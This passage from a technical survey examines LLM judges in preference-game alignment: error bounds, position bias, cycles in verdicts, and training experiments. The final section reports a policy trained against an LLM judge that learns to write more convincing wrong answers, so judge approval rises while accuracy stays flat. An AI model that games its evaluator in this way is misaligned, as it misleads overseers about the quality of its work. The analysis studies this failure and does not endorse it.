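then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the duality gap stays above a fixed constant in every round. The cause is that the policy almost never samples the responses that would reveal its weakness, so nobody is asked about them.

The strength of this result depends heavily on the penalty. For δ = 0.05, it rules out success until n(T + 1) reaches about 900 million at τ = 0.01, but only about 3,350 at τ = 0.02. At τ = 0.1 the condition cannot hold, so the result implies nothing. Weak penalties let the policy improve a lot, but ordinary self-play may miss something important when it uses them. Like Ye and colleagues, Nan and colleagues add a separate policy that searches for poorly covered opponents. Nan and colleagues prove that this removes the exponential requirement without fitting an explicit preference model, although their version for language models only approximates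 the theoretical search.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic about sampling from the current policy. It studies an online version of DPO, assuming that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the policy has a simple mathematical form, and that the feedback is drawn from the true preference probabilities. If each batch is large enough, every update brings the policy closer to the target, which makes the next batch more informative. To reach an error of ε, the method needs a number of comparisons proportional to ln(1/ε), while any method limited to the initial policy's responses needs a number proportional to 1/ε². For an error of 0.01, ln(1/ε) is about 4.6 and 1/ε² is 10,000, so the online method needs about 2,000 times fewer comparisons if the constants are similar.

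The two results conflict less than they seem to. Kim and colleagues require each batch to be larger than a threshold that depends on how well the current policy covers the target. In the worst case, this threshold grows exponentially with the distance between the policy and the target, though they note it may be far smaller than the largest probability ratio. Nan and colleagues describe what can happen when batches are too small to include the informative responses. Once those responses appear, new comparisons can help quickly.

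All of these guarantees assume that answers to new queries are drawn from P*, not from a fixed judge such as PairRM. More queries to a fixed judge only bring the policy closer to that judge's equilibrium. In the z example, the judge would repeat its mistake each time. Ye and colleagues' experiments have a similar limitation because they use a preference model built on LLaMA3-8B as P*. They can test whether the method learns that model's preferences, but not whether people share those preferences.

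### How much one wrong pair can cost

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) gives the most explicit link between the judge's errors and the policy's weakness. Its main method, Best-of-Nash, samples N responses from the reference policy, has the judge compare every pair, computes the equilibrium of the resulting game, and returns a response drawn from that equilibrium. Because the language model's weights stay fixed, the analysis can isolate the effect of the judge's errors.

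They use two quantities for each prompt x. The first, ε(x), is the judge's root-mean-square error on pairs whose two responses both come from the reference policy μ:

ε(x)² = average of (P̂(y ≻ y' | x) − P*(y ≻ y' | x))²

The second is universal coverage, C. For a given policy π, coverage is the average of π(y|x)/μ(y|x) over responses drawn from π, and C is the maximum coverage over all policies. A policy reaches this maximum by always returning the response least likely under the reference policy μ, so C equals one divided by that response's probability under μ. Despite the name, a high C means that the reference policy covers the possible responses poorly.

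Hosseini and colleagues prove that the duality gap under P* is at most 3εC, provided that N is at least 4 ln(2/ε) C. The main steps are as follows:

- Under P̂, no rival limited to the sampled responses beats the computed policy more than half the time, because the policy is an equilibrium of the judged game.
- Under P*, a rival can do better than this only by as much as the judge errs, on average, on contests between the rival and the policy.
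- Those contests may concentrate on pairs that are rare under the reference policy. An inequality of Cauchy and Schwarz shows that this concentration can multiply the error by at most C, so a rival's true win rate is at most 1/2 + εC.
- This would make the duality gap at most 2εC. The rest of the bound allows for a strong rival response that the N samples happened to miss.

To show that no method can do much better, Hosseini and colleagues construct two populations, A and B, for which the judge gives the same outputs. There are K responses, all equally likely under the reference policy, so C = K. The judge returns 1/2 + d for y1 against each other response and a tie for every other pair. People prefer y1 to y2 with probability 1/2 + 3d in population A but only 1/2 − d in population B, where y2 is therefore preferred. The judge is off by 2d on this pair in both populations and correct on all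 other pairs.

The table gives the probabilities for d = 0.141.

| Contest | Judge | People in world A | People in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 against y2 | 64% | 92% | 36% |
| y1 against any other response | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Any pair without y1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose a method returns y1 with probability p. In world A, a rival that always returns y1 beats it at least 1/2 + (1 − p)d of the time. In world B, a rival that always returns y2 beats it 1/2 + pd of the time. The method receives the same P̂ in both worlds, so p must be the same in both. Even the safest choice, p = 1/2, leaves a duality gap of at least d in one of the worlds. In terms of the judge's error, d = εC/(2√2).

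With four responses and an error of 0.1, the gap is at least 0.1 × 4 / 2.83 = 0.141, so in one of the two worlds some response beats the policy about 57% of the time. With 100 responses and an error of 0.004, the result is the same, even though the judge is exactly right on 4,949 of the 4,950 pairs. A method that follows the judge and always returns y1 does worse in world B, where y2 beats y1 64% of the time. The upper bound doesn't help in either case, because 3εC is 1.2 and a duality gap cannot exceed 1.

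More queries to the judge would not improve this result, because the judge gives the same answers in both worlds. Asking a few dozen people to compare y1 with y2 would almost certainly show which world is the actual one, since 92% of people prefer y1 in one world and 36% in the other. But a developer who did not know the construction would not know to check that pair. With 100 responses, they would have to consider all 99 pairs that include the judge's preferred response.

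The upper bound is also too weak to guarantee anything about free-form text. If each token in a 100-token response has a probability of one half given the tokens before it, the response has a total probability of 2^(−100), so C is at least 10^30. To keep 3εC below 1, the judge's error would have to be less than about 10^(−31). The guarantee would also require far more than the 64 samples that Hosseini and colleagues use in their main experiments. The theorem is more useful for understanding how the problem scales than for predicting how any real system performs.

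### Which comparisons the data must include

The bound for preference games grows faster with coverage than the bound for a single score. Hosseini and colleagues credit Huang and colleagues (2025) with showing that, when a true reward exists, the best achievable loss grows as the reward model's error times the square root of coverage. If the error is fixed, raising coverage from 4 to 100 multiplies the scalar bound by 5 and the preference-game bound by 25. The scalar bound also uses the coverage of a single policy, the one against which developers want to measure success, while the preference-game bound uses the maximum over all policies, because any of them might be the strongest rival.

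The scalar result measures success by a true reward, so it does not show that developers should always prefer reward models. When people's preferences are cyclic, no such reward exists, and the better rate would describe progress towards something other than the equilibrium. But when preferences are close to a single ranking, the game's generality may be a disadvantage, since a more flexible judge has more ways to be wrong about pairs that nobody compared.

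Some convergence proofs assume accuracy on every possible pair of responses. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, call this an "extremely strong condition", well beyond what ordinary supervised learning can promise. They note that earlier analyses relied on it, including that of Direct Nash Optimization. Their own method trains the policy so that changes in its log-probabilities predict the difference in reward between two responses. They assume only that these predictions are accurate on average over the training distribution.

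Under this weaker assumption, the best of the learned policies performs nearly as well as any policy that the training distribution covers. After T rounds, the shortfall is of the order of √(1/T) + √(Ce), where e is the mean squared prediction error and C is the largest ratio between a response's probability under the comparison policy and its probability under the data. If the comparison policy always returns a response that makes up 1% of the data, C is 100, and the error's contribution is ten times the root-mean-square error. If the data could never include that response, C is infinite and there is no guarantee.

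Gao and colleagues write that extending the analysis to cyclic preferences is straightforward, but their error term measures how well the policy fits the rewards it receives. The theorem takes those rewards as given, so it does not account for a judge that misrepresents people's preferences. A developer would have to add the judge's error to the learner's.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, examine which data are enough to find an equilibrium. Earlier work had shown that data covering the best policy are enough for a single learner with a reward, but Zhang and colleagues prove that they are not enough for several players. The data must also show what happens when one player departs from the equilibrium while the others keep to it, a condition they call unilateral coverage. They prove that unilateral coverage is sufficient, though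 the algorithm in the proof is too slow to use in practice.

Their setting differs from language-model alignment in that the players act over many steps, each has its own reward, and the feedback for each follows the Bradley-Terry model. But the reason for the condition seems to apply to alignment too. To know that A is an equilibrium, a developer needs to know that no other response beats it, and comparing A with itself cannot show this. If there are 100 responses and the equilibrium is a single one, the relevant comparisons are the 99 that include it, rather than all 4,950 pairs. Developers do not know the equilibrium in advance, which is another reason to gather some comparisons during training, once there is a plausible candidate.

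### Worst cases and ordinary judges

In the lower bound of Hosseini and colleagues, all of the judge's error falls on the pair where it does the most harm. The same average error can be almost harmless when it is spread over all pairs. If the judge in the example with 100 responses were off by 0.004 on every pair instead of 0.28 on one, no rival's true win rate against the judged equilibrium could exceed 50.4%. The duality gap would then be at most 0.008, compared with at least 0.141 in the worst case. The theorem does not distinguish between these two judges because ε is the same for both.

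Real judges probably fall somewhere between the two. Their errors are unlikely to be uniform, since a judge that favours long answers will make related mistakes on many pairs. The errors are also unlikely to fall on exactly the pair that an adversary would choose. But training makes responses that the judge overrates more likely, so overrating a rare response can matter much more after training than ε suggests. If the judge instead underrates a mediocre response, the error may never matter.

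Nobody can calculate ε from the accuracy figures that developers usually report. Suppose 60% of people prefer one response to another. A judge that returns 0.6 and a judge that returns 0.9 both pick the majority's favourite, so they agree with individual raters equally often, but their errors on this pair are 0 and 0.3. Measuring ε would take several human votes on each of many pairs from the reference policy, and rare pairs would still be largely untested.

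For these reasons, the theorems are better for identifying what could go wrong than for predicting how often it does. In experiments by Hosseini and colleagues, a language model favours their methods over the base policy on three datasets. This does not conflict with their lower bound, which requires only that some judge with the stated error fails. How bad a typical judge is depends on the size, direction and location of its errors, which only data can show.

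## Tests of judges: accuracy, consistency and cycles

Researchers can learn a lot about a judge without training a policy against it. They can check whether its verdicts match people's, whether they change when two responses switch order, and whether they form a cycle across three responses. The tests described here all use prompted language models as judges, so they are weaker evidence about small trained preference models such as PairRM.

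### Agreement with people

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested four language models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of responses in which people had checked which was better. The table shows each model's accuracy when it wrote a short explanation before its verdict and the researchers averaged its verdicts over both orders of the responses.

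| Judge | Ordinary chat | Hard chat | Safety | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.2% | 76.6% | 88.5% | 93.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.5% | 50.0% | 78.1% | 78.3% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 90.5% | 44.3% | 74.2% | 69.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 79.5% | 39.3% | 73.1% | 63.8% |

All four did much worse on the hard chat pairs, and two did worse than chance. Many of these pairs come from LLMBar, a test in which the worse response often looks better on the surface. Prometheus-2-7B scored below 50% even though its developers trained it specifically to evaluate other models' responses. A single accuracy figure is therefore of little use unless the test pairs resemble the ones the judge will face.

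A judge in the preference game also has to return the right probability, which is harder than picking the right winner. On a second collection, MT-Bench, Wang and colleagues measured accuracy only on the 1,132 of 1,814 pairs where the human raters all picked the same winner. The omitted pairs included those on which people disagreed. For the full set, they compared the judge's probability with the average human vote. Having GPT-4o reason before answering raised its accuracy on the unanimous pairs from 85.9% to 87.3%, but it also raised the root-mean-square error on the full set from about 0.32 to 0.37.

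These errors overstate ε, the judge's error relative to the true preferences, because each pair had fewer than two votes on average, too few to measure reliably what people prefer. But the noise affects both settings equally, so the comparison still suggests that reasoning made GPT-4o's probabilities worse. Wang and colleagues also checked whether a judge is less certain when people disagree. The correlation was weak for GPT-4o, at 0.19 to 0.27 in pairwise choices, and about zero for Llama-3.1-8B.

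*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports that a judge's agreement with reference ratings dropped sharply outside the material used to tune it. The judge rated directories of software from 1 to 5, and an automated process revised its prompt to bring its ratings closer to the reference ratings. The judge matched the human rating exactly on 80% of the 15 directories used for tuning, but with the same prompt it matched the reference rating on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If its ratings of the original 15 did not change, it matched on 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

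Overfitting to the 15 directories is a natural explanation, but other factors could have contributed. The judge matched 12 of the 15 reference ratings, a small sample that gives a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 96%. The source of the reference ratings also changed, because senior engineers had rated only those 15 directories and a model tuned to their ratings had labelled the rest. The judge also gave scores instead of comparing pairs. The result is a good reason to distrust accuracy measured on tuning data, but developers cannot use it to estimate how much a preference model's accuracy falls during self-play.

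To measure that, researchers would need to keep a preference model fixed and ask people to compare responses from successive versions of a policy. The test that found 78% agreement for the Nash-MD judge did not do this.

### What happens when the responses swap places

Many judges are biased towards the response shown first, or towards the one shown second. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured this position bias on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval. When GPT-4-Turbo compared answers from three models of similar quality, it favoured the same answer in both orders in only about 60% of comparisons. On 217 prompts (27%), all three verdicts stayed the same when the order was swapped. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, at least one verdict changed on more than 96% of prompts.

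This is a problem for the game, which requires the probabilities for a pair to sum to one when the responses swap places. Developers can guarantee this by averaging the two orders. If P̂(y, y') is the probability the judge gives to y when it reads y first, the averaged preference is

P̄(y ≻ y') = ½ [P̂(y, y') + 1 − P̂(y', y)]

Suppose the judge gives y a 90% chance of being preferred to y' when y comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second. Averaging over the two orders gives y 65% and y' 35%. Averaging doubles the number of queries and does not correct biases that do not depend on order, such as a preference for long answers.

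Averaging the judge's probabilities across the two orders preserves information that is lost when developers combine only its final verdicts. In the example, the judge picks y in one order and y' in the other, so combining the verdicts gives a tie, even though the judge was much more confident when it picked y. When Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B choose between a win, a loss and a tie, combining the two distributions before deciding raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%. Ties earn half a point on this measure, so much of the gain presumably came from resolving them. For GPT-4o, which contradicted itself less, accuracy rose only from 88.1% to 88.4%.

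Averaging a judge's preferences over both orders of two responses is less useful when the judge barely distinguishes between them. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo's averaged preferences clustered around one half because strong verdicts in opposite directions cancelled out. An average of one half can therefore mean that the judge rates the responses as equally good or that its verdicts depend mostly on their order.

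### Counting cycles

Xu and colleagues use two measures of inconsistency among three responses. The first is the percentage of prompts on which the verdicts are non-transitive, meaning that no ranking fits them. They treat any averaged probability between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie, so the count includes milder patterns as well as cycles. For example, A may beat B while both tie with C. A judge that cannot detect small differences would produce this pattern whenever C's quality lies between A's and B's, so it is not a sign of cyclic preferences. Without the tie rule, nearly all the remaining cases should be cycles, since exact ties are rare.

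This count ignores how strong a preference is. If A always beats B and B always beats C, it treats a 49% chance of A beating C the same as a 0% chance. The second measure is therefore graded. For each pair, Xu and colleagues use the other two comparisons to predict the probability under the Bradley-Terry model:

predicted log-odds of A over B = log-odds of A over C − log-odds of B over C

They then measure how far the predicted probabilities are from the actual ones using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two match, and average it over the three pairs.

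For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability two-thirds. From the first two probabilities, Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, but the judge gives 33%. The divergence between the two is 0.116, using natural logarithms. By symmetry it is the same for the other pairs, so the triple scores 0.116.

The graded measure can also be high when there is no cycle. A judge that gives A a 90% chance of beating B, and gives both A and B a 90% chance of beating C, ranks the three consistently. It still scores 0.075, about two-thirds of the score for the cycle above, because its probabilities don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. The measure therefore shows how much a scalar reward model would have to distort the judge's preferences, but not how cyclic they are.

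Xu and colleagues applied both measures to four sets of three models, chosen by win rate on AlpacaEval. The table gives the results averaged over the two orders.

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, tie rule | GPT-4-Turbo, no tie rule | GPT-4-Turbo, graded | GPT-3.5-Turbo, tie rule | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no tie rule | GPT-3.5-Turbo, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 3.98% | 0.25% | 0.112 | 21.37% | 1.12% | 0.265 |
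| Best far ahead, other two close | 5.96% | 1.24% | 0.134 | 22.48% | 0.25% | 0.259 |
| Top two close, third far behind | 3.98% | 0.99% | 0.122 | 22.86% | 1.86% | 0.263 |
| All close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 0.143 | 20.87% | 1.99% | 0.263 |

For GPT-4-Turbo, both measures are highest when the three models are close in quality. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern across all combinations of 20 models. In self-play, the policy's responses to a prompt come from the same model and are probably close in quality, so a judge may produce more cycles in training than when comparing very different systems.

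They also conclude that the weaker judge is more non-transitive, but this depends on the tie rule. With the rule, GPT-3.5-Turbo has two to six times as many non-transitive cases as GPT-4-Turbo. Without it, the percentages correspond to 42 cases for GPT-3.5-Turbo over the four sets and 43 for GPT-4-Turbo. Most of the difference therefore comes from near-ties, which are common for GPT-3.5-Turbo because its verdicts in the two orders cancel out. Its graded scores remain higher, but the published formula averages the divergences without first averaging the probabilities, so position bias may also explain part of that gap.

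Order effects are also closely associated with GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive verdicts. When it judged the three similar models with the tie rule, it had 68 non-transitive cases, and 67 of them were on prompts where swapping the order changed at least one verdict. Without the rule, 22 of the 23 cases were on such prompts, a rate of 3.7% on order-sensitive prompts and 0.5% on the others. Xu and colleagues argue that the judge's reasoning is a second, independent cause, but one case in 217 stable prompts is weak evidence for this. The correlation also does not prove that position bias causes the cycles, since closely matched answers could make both more likely.

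Compared with choosing an order at random, averaging the orders reduced non-transitive cases by 17% to 44% for GPT-4-Turbo, the stronger judge. The reduction was smallest for the three similar models. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging slightly increased the number of non-transitive cases.

The cycles largely disappear when verdicts are averaged over prompts. Xu and colleagues queried the judge twice in each order and found no cycle among the overall win rates of any three of the 20 models. With a single query in a random order, they found one: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B. The preference game can still have cycles even when they are rare between models, because a policy can respond differently to each prompt. A cycle on one prompt therefore affects the equilibrium there even if it cancels out in the average.

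### Reasoning first and scoring separately

In the test with three similar models, asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before it answered made it less sensitive to order, and the number of prompts on which all three verdicts stayed the same after the swap rose from 217 to 301. But the number of non-transitive cases also rose, from 68 to 153 with the tie rule and from 23 to 47 without it. Giving the judge a checklist of criteria instead left the number of non-transitive cases almost unchanged, at 64 with the tie rule and 23 without it.

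Wang and colleagues found a similar effect with other judges. They compared three ways of deciding which of two MT-Bench responses is better. The table shows the percentage of triples that were non-transitive, including some patterns with ties.

| Method | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, reasoning first | Llama-3.1-8B, direct | Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice, combining the two verdicts | 2.2% | 2.6% | 21.8% | 23.4% |
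| Pairwise choice, averaging probabilities first | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| Comparing distributions of separate scores | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Reasoning increased the rate of cycles in every row, though only slightly for GPT-4o. It also made pairwise choices more accurate, except for GPT-4o on RewardBench, where accuracy fell from 90.5% to 88.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 68.6% to 74.2% on RewardBench and from 76.5% to 80.0% on MT-Bench. A judge can therefore become more accurate and more cyclic at the same time, so a low rate of cycles is no substitute for checking accuracy.

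One likely reason is that reasoning makes the judge commit to an answer. On RewardBench, the average spread of GPT-4o's pairwise verdicts fell from 0.065 to 0.002 when it reasoned first. Suppose it then gives a response a 99.8% chance of winning in one presentation order and a 0.1% chance in the other. The average is 49.95%, so the result depends on a tiny difference in confidence between two contradictory verdicts. If this happens on several pairs, the averaged verdicts could easily form a cycle.

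In the third method, the judge scores each response from 1 to 9 without seeing the other. The researchers take the judge's probability for each possible score and calculate how likely a score drawn from one response's distribution is to exceed a score drawn from the other's. This can produce cycles in principle. Suppose the judge is equally likely to give A a score of 2, 4 or 9, B a score of 1, 6 or 8, and C a score of 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9, though all three have an average score of 5.

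In practice, such cycles almost never occurred. For Llama-3.1-8B, scoring responses separately nearly eliminated non-transitive cases and was more accurate than pairwise choice. For GPT-4o, separate scoring had little advantage over averaging the probabilities from both orders, and it was less accurate (87.8% against 90.5% on RewardBench, both without reasoning). The number of cycles therefore depends heavily on how developers query the judge, even when the model and the responses stay the same.

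Some of the missing cycles may have been real rather than errors. In the first section's example, three people rank three responses, and each response gets one first place, one second place and one third place. If the judge captured these ranks perfectly, all three responses would have the same score distribution, and every comparison would be a tie. The majority's cycle depends on which person gives which ranks, and separate distributions lose this information. This method would therefore miss the simplest kind of cycle that people with consistent preferences can produce.

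### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, study cycles in language models' judgments of which of two people has the more urgent claim to housing or emergency medical care. They describe a method from Jiang and colleagues that splits a set of comparisons into a part that fits a ranking and a cyclic part. When some pairs have not been compared, there can be a third part for inconsistencies around longer loops.

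For example, in the population of three types from the first section, y1 beats y3 by 0.192, y3 beats y2 by 0.192, and y2 beats y1 by 0.117. These margins sum to 0.5 around the loop, so the cyclic part gives each winner a margin of 0.167. Subtracting this from each margin leaves 0.025, 0.025 and −0.05, which fit a ranking of y1, then y3, then y2. The cyclic part makes up about 96% of the total squared size of the margins. If developers apply the same split to log-odds, the cyclic part is zero exactly when the Bradley-Terry model fits.

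Pokharel and colleagues use an older and simpler measure for their judges instead of calculating this split. Their measure, the coefficient of consistency, is one minus the number of cyclic triples divided by the largest number possible. With 30 cases, there are 4,060 triples, and at most 1,120 can be cyclic. A judge with 203 cyclic triples, or 5% of the total, would have a coefficient of 0.82, while one that chose at random between each pair would average about 0.09. The coefficient treats a cycle of 51% preferences the same as a cycle of 99% preferences.

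Pokharel and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on records from homelessness services and an emergency department. The proportion of cyclic triples stayed roughly constant as the groups of cases grew. In a Bradley-Terry model with evenly spaced scores, the proportion falls towards zero because adding cases makes most pairs easy to distinguish. The researchers present this as a qualitative difference between language models and the Bradley-Terry model.

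However, the constant rate follows largely from how the groups were chosen. They were random subsets of a fixed set of cases, so a random triple from any subset is a random triple from the full set. Its expected chance of being cyclic is the same whatever the subset's size, even if the judge follows Bradley-Terry exactly and every cycle is random noise. The judge also saw each pair in only one randomly chosen order, so position bias could have added cycles. The result therefore does not show that the judges have stable cyclic preferences.

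A judge can be consistent within one set of comparisons but produce a different ranking from another set. Llama-3-8B had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but Qwen2.5-7B produced the most similar overall rankings when Pokharel and colleagues repeated the process on different samples of pairs. A judge could even avoid cycles entirely while producing a new ranking each time, or be perfectly stable because it always repeats the same cycle. Researchers would need to repeat the same three comparisons several times to tell a lasting cycle from noise.

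### Whether people's preferences are cyclic

If people's preferences are cyclic, a judge that removes the cycles is making a mistake. The best-known evidence that individuals can have cyclic preferences is in Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He asked people to choose between gambles in which a larger prize came with a lower chance of winning. The prizes ranged from $4.00 to $5.00, and the chances from 11 in 24 down to 7 in 24. Some people chose the larger prize when they compared neighbouring gambles, which had similar chances, but chose the smaller prize when they compared the two extreme gambles, where the difference in chances was hard to ignore.

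The same could happen with responses from language models. A rater might ignore small differences in accuracy and choose the better-written response when comparing A with B and B with C, but notice the larger difference between A and C and choose the more accurate response. However, Tversky selected 8 of 18 volunteers because their early choices suggested that they might form cycles, so his study is evidence that some people do, but not that this is common.

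Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reconsidered Tversky's data along with data from more than 20 other studies. They objected to the usual test, which looks for cycles in the option a person chooses most often from each pair. Someone who wavers between several consistent rankings can fail this test without ever holding a cyclic preference. They instead asked whether some mixture of consistent rankings could explain the choices. For three options, this requires

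1 ≤ P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) + P(C ≻ A) ≤ 2

A consistent ranking must agree with at least one of the three statements and can agree with at most two, which gives the lower and upper limits. Regenwetter and colleagues found that many of the datasets designed to produce cycles were consistent with these mixtures. This greatly weakens the evidence that individuals have cyclic preferences, though it does not prove that they never do. Wang and colleagues treat human intransitivity as established, citing a 2015 paper by Klimenko, but this seems too confident a claim about individuals.

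This dispute does not affect the evidence for groups, since pooling the preferences of consistent people can create a cycle. The same limits apply to a group's probabilities, because they are averages over its members. In the example with three people, each probability is two-thirds and the sum is exactly 2, which is as strong as an evenly balanced cycle can get when everyone is consistent. Experiments on gambles cannot show how often real raters produce such cycles when they compare responses.

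### Finding out where a judge's cycle came from

The limit of 2 gives a simple first check. Suppose a judge gives A an 80% chance against B, B 80% against C, and C 80% against A. The sum is 2.4, so no population of people with consistent preferences could produce these probabilities. Either some people have cyclic preferences themselves, or at least one of the judge's probabilities is wrong. Even if the probabilities are too high, the cycle may be real, since true probabilities of 60% would form the same cycle with a sum of 1.8. A cycle with a sum below 2 could still come from the judge's errors rather than from people's preferences.

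A direct test would require human comparisons of the same responses. It could go as follows:

- Researchers find triples on which a fixed judge repeatedly produces a cycle after they average the two orders.
- They match these with other triples that are equally close in quality but on which the judge produces no cycle.
- They ask the same group of people to compare all three pairs in each triple, without telling them which triples the judge found cyclic.
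- They check whether the majority's preferences form a cycle in the judge's direction more often in the first group than in the second.

If they do, the judge's cycles probably reflect people's preferences; otherwise, they probably come from the judge itself. Asking the same people about all three pairs would also help distinguish cycles in individuals' preferences from cycles that appear only when votes are pooled. The comparison group is needed because small samples can produce cycles by chance. If people are evenly split on all three pairs and researchers collect one independent vote on each, the votes form a cycle a quarter of the time.

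The test would be expensive but feasible. If 60% of people prefer one response, about 65 votes give a 95% chance that the sample's majority matches the population's. With 100 triples in each group, the test would need 39,000 votes, fewer than half as many as Munos and colleagues used to train their judge.

Researchers could also test trained preference models without human raters. They could simulate raters whose preferences are individually consistent and do not cycle when pooled, train a preference model on their choices, and count the cycles it produces on new responses. Any cycles would have to come from sampling noise or the model itself. Repeating the test with simulated raters whose pooled preferences do cycle would show whether the model can learn those cycles and extend them correctly to pairs it has not seen.

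None of the four studies of judges discussed here ran either test. Wang and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences existed, and gave this as one reason for treating transitivity as the sign of a better judge. MT-Bench has human votes on many of the pairs for which they measured GPT-4o's cycles, but 3,355 votes on 1,814 pairs are far too few per pair to separate real cycles from chance.

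## Training experiments: what policies learn from a flawed judge

Tests on a fixed set of responses cannot show what happens when a policy adapts to its judge. To find out, researchers have to train a policy against the judge and then check it by a standard not used in training. The clearest such experiment uses school mathematics, where every question has one right answer. Experiments closer to the preference game have had to rely on weaker checks.

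### Approval without accuracy

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, on questions from GSM8K. The same model served as policy and judge. A round of training went as follows:

- The policy wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, each with a final number and some working.
- The judge read the question and one answer, without seeing the correct number, and gave a score between 0 and 1. A score of at least 0.5 counted as acceptance.
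- The program paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question, then used DPO to make the accepted ones more probable.

Zhou then compared the policy's answers to 1,319 new questions with the answer key, which neither the policy nor the judge had seen. Zhou also stopped the policy from reasoning at length before answering, which cut its accuracy to about 21% and left the judge many mistakes to catch.

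Averaged over three runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8% with training, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The judge had accepted about 96% of correct answers from the start, so almost all the additional answers it accepted were wrong. In one run, it accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards.

Because the policy and the judge were the same model, the judge might have become more lenient during training. But when Zhou had the original, untrained model judge answers to a sample of 128 questions, it accepted 89% of the wrong answers written after training, up from 65% of those written before. The policy made about as many mistakes as before, but they were more convincing. The wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average than before training, with tidy working but faulty arithmetic.

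Zhou also repeated the training with the same data and algorithm but rewarded answers for matching the answer key. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the gap between approval and accuracy barely changed. In the corresponding runs rewarded by the judge, approval rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. The inflation therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not from DPO itself.

### How large the gap can get

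The gap between approval and accuracy has a simple ceiling. Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then:

approval = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

approval − a = (1 − a)f − am ≤ 1 − a

The last step holds because f cannot exceed 1 and am cannot be negative. The gap can therefore be at most 79 points for a policy that is right 21% of the time, and at most 10 points for one that is right 90% of the time. The table shows how close training came to this maximum in four settings.

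| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics, little reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics, little reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics, full reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
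| Qwen3-4B, questions about common misconceptions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | Not reported |

The bound, which Zhou calls falsifiable, can be violated only if a is the policy's accuracy before training, as in the table. It would then fail if training made the policy much less accurate, which did not happen here. If a is instead the policy's current accuracy, no data could violate the bound, since no judge can approve more than 100% of answers.

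A poor judge can also produce a small gap. In the third row, the judge accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but there were too few of them to widen the gap much. A high ceiling doesn't guarantee a large gap. When Llama-3.1-8B served as both policy and judge, the judge initially accepted only 13% of wrong answers, and approval diverged from accuracy less than it had with Qwen. Zhou suggests multiplying the share of wrong answers by the judge's rate of accepting them, and using the product to rank settings by risk before training.

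Open-ended tasks such as writing summaries or giving advice have no accuracy in this sense, so the formula doesn't directly apply to them, but the same reasoning probably holds. A judge's mistakes can do more damage where the policy often writes poor responses, because more of its output can gain approval without getting better.

### Second opinions from other judges

Zhou had several models judge the same answers from one run to test whether the policy had only learned the quirks of one judge. If it had, the other judges should have caught its mistakes. The table also gives the rate at which each judge accepted correct answers, because a judge that accepts everything is useless.

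| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Correct answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 65% | 91% | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 94% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 65% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three accepting | 44% | 55% | 64% |

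Every judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Llama's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose least, by 9 points, but Llama also rejected a third of the correct answers. Requiring Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma to agree worked little better than using Llama alone. After training, an answer that all three accepted was right about 23% of the time, compared with 20% for an answer picked at random. That result comes from the mildest of three runs, and on average the panel accepted 65% of wrong answers after training.

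Panels work well when their members make unrelated mistakes. Suppose that half of a policy's wrong answers look plausible, and that each of three judges accepts 90% of these and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts half of all wrong answers, so if their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept only 12.5%. But because the judges tend to accept the same wrong answers, all three accept 36.5%. If training then makes every wrong answer look plausible, this rises to 73%.

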